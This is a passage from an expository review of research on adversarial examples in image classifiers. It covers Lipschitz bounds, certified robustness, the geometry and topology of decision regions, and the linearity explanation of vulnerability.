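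Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to large networks. They found the largest steepness of ResNet-50, a photograph classifier, across 200,000 ImageNet images. The product of the layers' maximum steepnesses was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. Steeper points could still lie between the sampled images, so they took the 1,000 photographs at which a smaller network, ResNet-18, was steepest and measured the steepness at a million blends of them. The steepness values rose by less than a factor of two.

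In a toy problem with three classes in a plane, the steepness was 135.8 at the steepest training point and 144.2 at the steepest of a million points across the plane. The product of the layers was 389.1. These tests make it unlikely that there are much steeper places near the data, the region that matters for adversarial examples.

Training makes the function steeper. On a simplified version of MNIST, Khromov and Singh found that the maximum steepness at the training points grew 63-fold in a narrow network and 40-fold in a very wide one. Some of this growth may be just rescaling, because the standard loss can keep falling as the scores grow, even after the predicted labels are correct. However, they saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, which lacks this property.

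A steepness of around 100 is enough for adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues moved a CIFAR-10 photograph in the direction that initially lowers the margin fastest. For ResNet-56, a standard network, the margin fell from 10.2 to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average of 146 per unit of distance. Spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, a distance of 0.07 changes each value by about a third of a brightness step.

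For comparison, suppose two photographs of different classes are 15 units apart, and the network scores each photograph's own class 10 higher than the other's. The difference between the two class scores then changes by 20 from one photograph to the other, an average of about 1.3 per unit. The function is about a hundred times as steep in the adversarial direction.

### Gradient or curvature

The margin can drop quickly in two ways. If it falls steeply from the start, the gradient at the image accounts for the label change. If it falls gently at first and then faster, curvature contributes. In a ReLU network, curvature can only mean that the gradient changes from one facet to the next.

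The evidence favours the gradient as the main cause. In the ResNet-56 example, the path to the boundary is a straight line along the gradient at the image, so an attacker would not need to know whether the function curves later on. At the images where Khromov and Singh found the network steepest, it was also nearly as steep as anywhere they measured nearby. But those images were extremes, and they note that the average steepness can be far lower than the largest. In their toy problem, the function was steepest at the decision boundary, as one would expect if the output falls faster as the input nears the boundary. These measurements therefore leave open how much curvature adds for a typical image.

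### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The guaranteed distance is then the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes one pass through the network. Researchers usually build such layers from orthogonal matrices, which turn or reflect vectors without changing their length.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weights orthogonal. The earliest adds a penalty to the loss that is zero only when WᵀW equals the identity matrix, which brings the weights close to orthogonal, but without any guarantee. Another trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for any θ. The newest changes the training step so that the weights stay orthogonal throughout. Many networks with orthogonal weights also replace the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a function that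 preserves the length of its input vector, such as the absolute value.

In principle, limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not reduce the accuracy it can reach. For any classifier with two classes, however intricate its decision boundary, we can define an image's score as its distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an image by r changes this distance by at most r, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it produces the same labels as the original classifier. The limit does rule out a large margin close to a boundary.

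Training therefore has to push the boundary away from the images, for instance with a loss that penalises any margin below √2·ε. At the photograph where ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, a 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which guarantees that the boundary is at least about 0.24 away. Its boundary was more than three times as far away as ResNet-56's, even though its margin was a thirtieth of the size.

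### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can be applied to any classifier, however steep. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, has the classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the image changes slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts but still overlaps heavily with the old one. The share p of copies that get the most common label can therefore change only slowly as the image changes.

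Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, if p is above one half, the label stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guarantee extends to a distance of 1.16. Brau and colleagues show that this guarantee is another form of the margin guarantee. As a function of the input, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, and it has to fall to zero before the winning label can lose its majority.

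Nobody can compute p exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, often 99.9%. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, researchers can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the guaranteed distance to 3.2σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. It used a 2022 method by Carlini and colleagues, in which a second network removes most of the noise before classification. Raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 48.0%. The paper's own method chooses σ for each image and uses a second round of smoothing to guarantee that the choice stays the same for nearby images.

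### How much the guarantees cover

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and is guaranteed to label the same way after any change within a stated distance. *LiST* (2026) points out that it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The best recent figures for 1-Lipschitz networks come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trained networks with up to two billion weights. The table compares them with the figures Sun and colleagues measured for Carlini and colleagues' smoothing method. The numbers in brackets are ℓ2 distances.

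| Images and method | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% (0.5), 35.3% (0.75) |
| ImageNet, 1-Lipschitz, trained for small distances | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet, 1-Lipschitz, trained for large distances | 41.0% | 22.4% (1) |
| ImageNet, smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% (0.5), 52.4% (1), 34.8% (1.5) |

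On ImageNet, smoothing does much better. Sun and colleagues' own method reaches 48.0% at a distance of 1, less than the fixed noise level does in the table, but it certifies 17.0% at a distance of 2, where the fixed level certifies nothing.

All these distances are small. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, four times the largest distance in the first row. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all colour values changes each value by two thirds of a brightness step. The best method in the table certifies only about half of the photographs even against changes this faint.

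Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs only one pass per image. With 10,000 noisy copies, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 100,000 copies each, at more than 1,500 processor-hours.

The Lipschitz proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The function a computer runs changes in tiny steps, so it is not strictly Lipschitz. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes cases in which rounding broke the guarantees of a program that had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can cause such failures for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. To fix this, Murray bounds the rounding error separately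 and allows for it in the guarantee.

### Stable networks that training does not find

The certified networks on ImageNet are far from being both accurate and stable. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that, for certain classification problems, a network that is both exists, but training with a fixed architecture produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable.

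These two statements are compatible because the size of the stable network has to depend on the data. If developers fix the number and width of the layers beforehand, the stable network is not among the candidates, so even a better training algorithm cannot find it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, a suitable network exists and comes close to minimising a standard training loss, but no randomised algorithm can compute it with probability above one half.

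The theorem depends on a fixed architecture and on classification problems constructed for the proof, and it does not show that recognising photographs is such a problem. Hu and colleagues also fixed their architecture before training, and their network is provably stable and correct on 68.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at a distance of 0.28. A network with a fixed architecture can therefore be usefully stable on natural images, but the theorem shows that training may not find a stable network even when one exists.

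## The shape of the regions a network assigns to each class

Szegedy and colleagues described their suspected pockets of error as extremely rare but "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A real number picked at random is practically never rational (a fraction of whole numbers), yet there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* illustrates this with a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets the rational ones wrong. It makes no mistakes on a random test set, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number in the set.

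### Why the errors cannot be dense

A network with continuous scores cannot compute the toy classifier's function, in which every ball around a correctly classified image contains errors. If the network classifies an image correctly with a positive margin, that margin changes continuously with the pixels, so it stays above zero throughout some ball around the image. As in the margin guarantee, this ball contains no errors, though it may be tiny.

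The same argument applies to an adversarial example. If the network scores the wrong class above every other class by a positive margin there, all images in some ball around the example get the same wrong label.

This argument does not rule out a looser version of the guess, in which the wrong labels could form small islands, one or more near each image, separate from the main region of the wrong class. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* objects that nobody has explained how training would create these islands. The idea can also be tested. If it is right, every path from an adversarial example to ordinary images with the same label should pass through a different label, and the wrong labels near an image should lie in only a few directions.

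### Paths between images

A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path that stays inside it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, searched for such paths in CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Their method starts with the straight line between two images that get the same label. If the line leaves the region, the method moves its midpoint by the smallest perturbation that gives the midpoint that label. It then repeats the process on each half of the path until every point sampled along the path has the same label as the two images.

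The group tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs with the same predicted label. In the second, one was a photograph from another class, perturbed so that the network gave it the same label as the other image. In the third, one was random noise, perturbed in the same way. The method found a path for every pair, and the paths were approximately straight.

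The second setting tests the island idea directly. An altered photograph that a network labels "ostrich" seems to belong to the same region as photographs of real ostriches. If even 0.3% of such images had been on islands, there would have been only about a 5% chance of 1,000 successes in a row. However, the experiment covered only one network and did not check the labels between the sampled points.

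The region for each class is connected but not convex. In a convex region, every mixture of images from the region also belongs to it. When Fawzi and colleagues mixed two images with the same label, the mixture kept the label about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more images usually did not keep it.

The path search probably succeeds for the same reason that adversarial attacks do. The region of the desired label passes close to almost any image, so a small change can give a misclassified midpoint that label. The network's vulnerability to such changes may therefore help keep its regions connected, and it is not evidence that they are fragmented.

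### What width and depth allow

The region a deep network assigns to a class can be split into separate pieces. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that deep ReLU networks can produce exponentially more of these pieces than networks with one hidden layer. Under some conditions, narrow networks can produce only connected regions.

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove this for networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it, counting the input as the first. The proof also requires that the weight matrices have full rank, which trained matrices almost always do, and that the nonlinear function is continuous, always increasing and able to take any value. The leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, is one such function.

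The proof works backwards from the output. The final scores are linear in the last hidden layer's activations, so each class occupies one convex region there. A layer that is no wider than its input can produce every output, and the inputs that lead to any one output form a point or a flat sheet. The inputs that lead to a connected region are therefore connected too. This argument fails for a wider layer because its outputs fill only a thin slice of a larger space, and that slice may intersect a connected region in two separate places. In an experiment with two inputs, three hidden units were enough to produce a disconnected region.

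Forcing a class's region to be connected can create adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues rotated a single handwritten 1. Rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction formed one class, and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the other, so the second class had two separate parts with the first class between them. A network with 784 hidden units, as many as the input has pixels, learned the training images perfectly, but by the theorem, its region for the second class had to be connected. They found a path between the two parts that ran through images that look like members of the first class, yet every image sampled along it got the second label with high confidence. They conclude that a classifier can be vulnerable because it is too simple.

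The theorem does not cover most image classifiers, so it cannot be the general explanation. It does not hold for the ordinary ReLU, for which the paper gives a counterexample, and many networks have a first layer wider than their input. ResNet-50, for instance, turns the 150,528 values of a photograph into 802,816 in its first layer. If such a network has connected regions, its width is not the reason.

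### Loops and holes

A connected region can still have holes. A ring drawn on paper is in one piece, but a loop that runs around it cannot shrink to a point without crossing the gap in the middle. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Equivalently, every loop is the edge of a disk-like surface that stays inside the region. Three-dimensional space is still simply connected after a ball is removed, because a loop can slip past the ball, but not after an infinitely long line is removed, because a loop around the line cannot shrink to a point without crossing it.

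Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tried to fill loops with surfaces that stay inside a single class's region. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, using the 2017 path method for each side, and stretched a mesh of four-cornered patches across it. If a patch contained a sampled point with another label, they divided it into four smaller patches and moved any new corner with the wrong label back into the region. They accepted a patch if every point on a test grid had the right label, or if its corners did and were all within half a brightness step of each other per colour value, measured as a root mean square.

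They tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and networks built on self-attention, and filled all 6,000. Loops were harder to fill in some networks than in others. The first unrepaired patch was good enough for 41.5% of the loops in Swin-T, a self-attention network, but for only 6.5% in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network where loops took about 24,000 patches on average.

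The corrections were small. In three surfaces examined closely, none moved a point more than a twentieth of a brightness step from the average of its neighbours. As with the paths, the surface can stay inside the region because the region is always close by.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, researchers filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. This suggests that simple regions result partly from training, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, a raw random network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so the researchers subtracted each class's average score to obtain several regions, which changed the classifier. Second, the other 643 searches stopped at the limit on subdivisions, which does not prove that those regions have holes.

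The successes do not prove that the regions have no holes either. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed when the hole's radius was half a brightness step or more, but it missed holes half that size. For a CIFAR image, half a step in every colour value is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.11. In the earlier example, the boundary of ResNet-56 lay 0.07 from the photograph, so the method could miss a hole as wide as the gap between an image and the boundary.

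A finer check reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. With the limit set at an eighth of a brightness step, 118 of 121 attempts on ImageNet networks succeeded, and the other three failed during repair. When two finished surfaces were resampled densely, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label, and the other six lay inside patches that had been accepted because they were small. The surfaces could also extend outside the permitted range of pixel values, so some of their points may not be valid images.

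### How layers bring a class together

Images of one class can be scattered widely in the input space, yet the last layer has to separate the classes with flat boundaries. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) measured how the layers before it make this possible. They used Betti numbers, which count features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. The first counts the shape's separate pieces, the second its loops and the third its enclosed hollows. A solid ball has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, and a hollow sphere has 1, 0, 1.

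They trained small networks to classify artificial data almost perfectly, such as nine discs of one class set into holes in a larger disc of the other. They then computed the Betti numbers of each class after every layer. The numbers fell through the layers, nearly always until each class was a single piece without holes. ReLU networks simplified the classes in fewer layers than networks with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. The ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, so it can fold separate pieces onto each other. The hyperbolic tangent never maps two numbers to the same value, so it can change the topology only through a computer's rounding.

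Handwritten digits showed the same trend. The group reduced MNIST images to 50 coordinates and trained networks to tell zeros from other digits. At the finest scale they used, the sum of the Betti numbers of the zeros fell from 525 at the input to 1 after the sixth layer of a ReLU network. These counts depend heavily on the scale, because a finite sample of points has no definite shape. At the coarsest scale, the zeros already formed a single piece at the input. The computation was not feasible for photograph collections such as CIFAR-10.

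The path and loop experiments examined the regions around the data, whereas Naitzat and colleagues measured the shape of the data itself. Their result suggests how a network can gather scattered images into one region, but gathering the images of a class does not by itself move the boundary away from them.

### How much the boundary bends

If the wrong labels near an image formed small islands, the boundary around them would have to bend sharply. Curvature measures this bending. Take a point on the boundary and slice the boundary with a plane that contains the direction perpendicular to it and one direction v along it. The slice is a curve, and its curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. If F is the difference between the two tied scores and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the curvature in direction v is

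κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F‖).

The first principal curvature is the boundary's largest curvature in any direction. Each later one is the largest curvature among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. A boundary in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures. A value of zero means the boundary is flat in that direction.

Fawzi and colleagues computed these values for two CIFAR-10 networks, at the boundary points closest to 1,000 images. The large majority were near zero, and the boundary curved strongly in only a few directions. Many of these directions were the same from image to image. The group collected 200 of them from training images and measured the share of a perturbation's length that lies in the space they span. The share was 0.64 and 0.60 for adversarial perturbations in the two networks, 0.25 for random perturbations, and about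 0.1 for the difference between two photographs. The networks are therefore vulnerable in the directions in which the boundary bends.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, dispute the curvature formulas used in earlier work. They tested two of these formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known, and both gave wrong values. One has the same form as the formula in the 2017 paper and does not scale the gradient to length 1. The other does, and its errors are exactly what one extra zero in the list of curvatures would produce. The finding that most directions are flat should therefore still hold when the gradient is scaled. Paiton and colleagues' own formula also gave much larger curvatures in adversarial directions than in random ones. They found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

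### How near the boundary stays

The same group measured how many directions reach the boundary within a short distance. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the smallest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50 directions. The table shows accuracy after a step of a given ℓ2 length in the first, fifth and tenth directions. Without a step, accuracy was 95.3% for the standard network and 90.8% for the adversarially trained one.

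| Network and length of step | First | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.1 | 51.4% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Standard, 0.25 | 1.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Standard, 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.5 | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Adversarially trained, 1 | 36.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 2 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

A step of 0.5, if spread evenly, changes each colour value by only about two brightness levels. For the standard network, it was enough to reach the boundary in all ten directions for every image. The distance to the boundary kept growing slowly in later directions, and in the standard network the perturbations became noticeable to the eye only after the fiftieth. The boundary was usually close in random combinations of the 50 directions too, although for some images it was much further away between the chosen directions than along them.

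Paiton and colleagues conclude that these results contradict the idea of isolated pockets. The results do rule out narrow pockets that lie in only one or two directions from an image. But the search stopped at 50 of 3,072 directions, so the full number of vulnerable directions is unknown. The distances for random combinations also exclude combinations for which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range, up to 60% of them for the standard network. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

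A region can be in one piece, apparently without holes, and still have its boundary close to nearly every image in it. A long, narrow ribbon is also one piece without holes, yet every point on it is near an edge.

This also removes the puzzle that led to the comparison with rational numbers, because errors don't have to lie in pockets to be close to every image and almost impossible to hit by chance. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that the boundary looks far away in most random cross-sections, and that linear classifiers, whose boundaries are perfectly flat, resist random noise in the same way. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. A random step typically moves only about 1/55 of its length towards the boundary, because 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. It therefore typically has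 to be about 5.5 long to cross, which means noise of around 25 brightness levels in every colour value. An attack that moves straight towards the boundary needs a step of just over 0.1.

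## The view that many tiny changes add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first detailed explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that networks behave too much like linear functions, and that a linear function of many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. This explanation doesn't require pockets or curved boundaries, and it contradicts the earlier suspicion of Szegedy and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are highly nonlinear.

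### The arithmetic

Take a linear score w·x, which multiplies each of the d pixel values by its own weight and adds up the results. Suppose no value may change by more than ε. The perturbation that raises the score most adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the score rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

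If all the weights have the same size m, this comes to εmd. If the signs of the changes are random instead, about half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel and typically leave a change of around εm√d. The aligned perturbation therefore has √d times the effect of a random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

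For example, let the weight vector have length 1. With a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, random signs typically move the score by 0.03, while aligned signs move it by 1.74. On the larger photograph, with half the budget, the figures are 0.016 and 6.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to accidental steganography, the hiding of a message inside a picture. A linear classifier responds to whatever matches its weights, even when a much stronger signal, such as the photograph itself, is also present.

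By the same arithmetic, training on noisy images should give little protection, because random noise hardly moves the score. The group tested this on MNIST with maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. An attack with a budget ε of 0.25 fooled an ordinary maxout network on 89.4% of digits. It still fooled 86.2% after training with a random change of +ε or −ε at each pixel, but only 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

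### From linear scores to networks

Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Designers of older networks with S-shaped activation functions tried to keep the inputs near the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear around each image and used its gradient in place of w. This gives the one-step attack described earlier, which they named the fast gradient sign method. For a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. They took the method's success against neural networks as evidence that networks also behave almost linearly.

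| Classifier and images | Budget | Error on altered images | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two regression models are linear classifiers. On unaltered 3s and 7s, logistic regression had an error of only 1.6%. The budgets are large by later standards, and a change of 0.25 is easy to see. The group argued that a change of this size was acceptable because an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with 8/255.

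The high confidence fits the linear view too, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in the same direction. When the group varied ε for a single digit and plotted the ten class scores, the lines were nearly straight between a few bends, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. A maxout network also gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of random noise images, and softmax regression did so for 59.8%.

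For contrast, the group tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fall off with distance from a stored pattern. When shown noise, it never gave any digit a probability above one half. On adversarially altered digits it was still wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. The nonlinearity lowered the network's confidence but did not make it accurate. RBF units also generalise poorly, and the group could not train deep versions that both fitted the data and resisted attack.

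### A linear account of transfer

Under the linear view, an adversarial example made for one network can fool a second if the perturbation is large enough and points broadly in a direction that raises the second network's loss. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, it would be surprising for two networks to have them in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. That classifier's weights change little from one sample of training images to another, so the harmful directions stay the same.

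To test this, they altered images of digits to make a maxout network misclassify them, then gave the same images to other classifiers. When softmax regression was also wrong, its answer matched the maxout network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the much less linear RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Averaging the outputs of several networks did not remove the shared directions. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks got 87.9% of digits wrong when the attack had targeted only one of them.

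In these results, a large part of the shared errors matches what a linear classifier does. This does not show that linearity is the reason, because classifiers trained on the same images could also make the same errors by learning the same patterns.

### Image size and the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the effect of a perturbation to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this to √d in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). A network usually starts training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps the activations at a similar scale from layer to layer. A typical first-layer weight is then proportional to 1/√d, so the combined effect of d aligned changes grows as d/√d, or √d.

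The group proved that the same rule holds for whole networks at the start of training. A perturbation with a small budget ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖∇ₓ loss‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient values. In fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, this sum grows as √d. The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent with the usual variance, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. Depth and layout hardly matter, because the smaller weights exactly offset the larger number of paths from a pixel to the output. Starting with even smaller weights would not solve the problem, because the signal would fade in a deep network and training would fail.

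Training could in principle undo this dependence on size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, then training networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. After training, the sum of the absolute gradient values still grew as √d, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, though accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. Copied pixels add no information and make the task no harder, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. Adversarial training weakened and eventually removed the dependence on image size, but accuracy began to fall at about the point where the dependence disappeared.

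### Theorems on networks with random weights

Several theorems show that networks with random weights are vulnerable before any training. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that following the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough for random two-layer networks.

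Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks. Their theorem is about ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and a single output f(x), whose sign is the label. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers, and every layer has to be wide enough, though the layers may differ greatly in width. For any fixed input x other than zero, with probability at least 1 − p, a single step along the gradient flips the sign of f, and the length of this step is at most

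c · ‖x‖₂ · √(log(1/p) / d),

where c depends only on the number of layers.

The proof shows that such a network is almost linear near x. If x is scaled to have length √d, the output f(x) is at most a constant, the gradient's length is at least a constant, and the gradient barely changes in a large ball around x. A step of constant length, which is small compared with √d, is therefore enough to change the output's sign. Some ReLUs switch inside the ball, but in a wide network this has little effect on the gradient. The output is small because a random weight vector in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given image, and random noise rarely fools a classifier for the same reason.

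Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers nonlinear functions besides the ReLU. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95, again at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs. They assume a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and a smooth nonlinear function, which excludes the ReLU. They also point out that even a random linear classifier usually has no adversarial examples at distances much smaller than ‖x‖/√d.

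The theorems' implications for real networks are less clear. Bartlett and colleagues require the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In their proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers, which demands widths far beyond those of any real network. They also prove that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples.

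The larger gap is that the theorems cover random weights, while networks in use have trained ones. A random network has no correct answers, so the theorems show only that a small change to the input can flip its label. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled the MNIST images to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1, and found an adversarial example within a few units for most of 1,000 digits. That distance agrees with the theory in order of magnitude.

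Trained photograph classifiers can be more fragile than networks with random weights. The quantity ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, which is about 0.5 for an ordinary photograph of any size. In the earlier ResNet-56 example, the boundary was 0.07 away. The comparison is rough because the theorems don't specify the constants, but it suggests that training can add to the vulnerability already present with random weights.

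### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original argument leaves out how large the score was before the change. If pixel values and weights keep the same distribution as an image gets larger, the score w·x grows in proportion to d, just as the change does, so the ratio between them stays the same.

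They trained linear support vector machines to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, once at the original 28 by 28 pixels and once on digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the attack had to change the images by an ℓ2 distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool when the images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

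Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100-pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier assigned weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right half. An attack has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and people also see the resulting image as halfway between the classes.

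Whether dimension matters depends on how the weights relate to the image. The smallest ℓ∞ change that brings a linear score to zero is

|w·x| / ‖w‖₁.

With weights of a fixed typical size, the denominator grows as d. If the weights match a pattern that fills the image, as in the black-and-white problem, the numerator also grows as d and the distance stays the same. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the numerator grows only as √d, and the distance shrinks as 1/√d. The theorems on random networks describe this second case.

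This probably also explains why enlarging the images made Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks more vulnerable but not their support vector machines. When an image contains several copies of a pixel, a linear classifier can divide the old weight equally among them, which leaves its score and robustness unchanged. Training a support vector machine leads to this solution because it keeps the weights small. A network starts with a different random weight for each copy. These differences cancel out on real images, where the copies are equal, so training does little to remove them, but an attacker can change each copy separately. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspected something similar when they saw gradients shrink on the training images and grow on the test images. They thought networks might revert to the properties of their random starting weights away from the training data.

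Petersen and Zech show that, when the classifier and the true labelling rule are both linear, a correctly classified image has an adversarial example whenever it lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one. The black-and-white problem has none because the two boundaries coincide. A linear classifier therefore has adversarial examples only when its weights differ from the features that define the classes. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, boundary tilting, describes how training produces this difference.

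They also doubt that we can learn much about deep networks from MNIST examples for linear classifiers. The perturbations that fool the linear classifiers are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Those that fool deep networks on photographs are far fainter and look like fine noise. The linear argument explains why small changes add up, but it doesn't predict how small they can be on a given set of images.

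### How straight the path to the boundary is

For a ReLU network, the linear argument is exact as long as the step to the boundary stays on one flat facet. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur tested whether it does. Their method computes every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one facet to the next. They applied it to lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method.

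The lines crossed many facets. In an ordinary MNIST network, the adversarial direction typically crossed 1.36 times as many as a random direction. A network could still be nearly linear if neighbouring facets had almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. They differed by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

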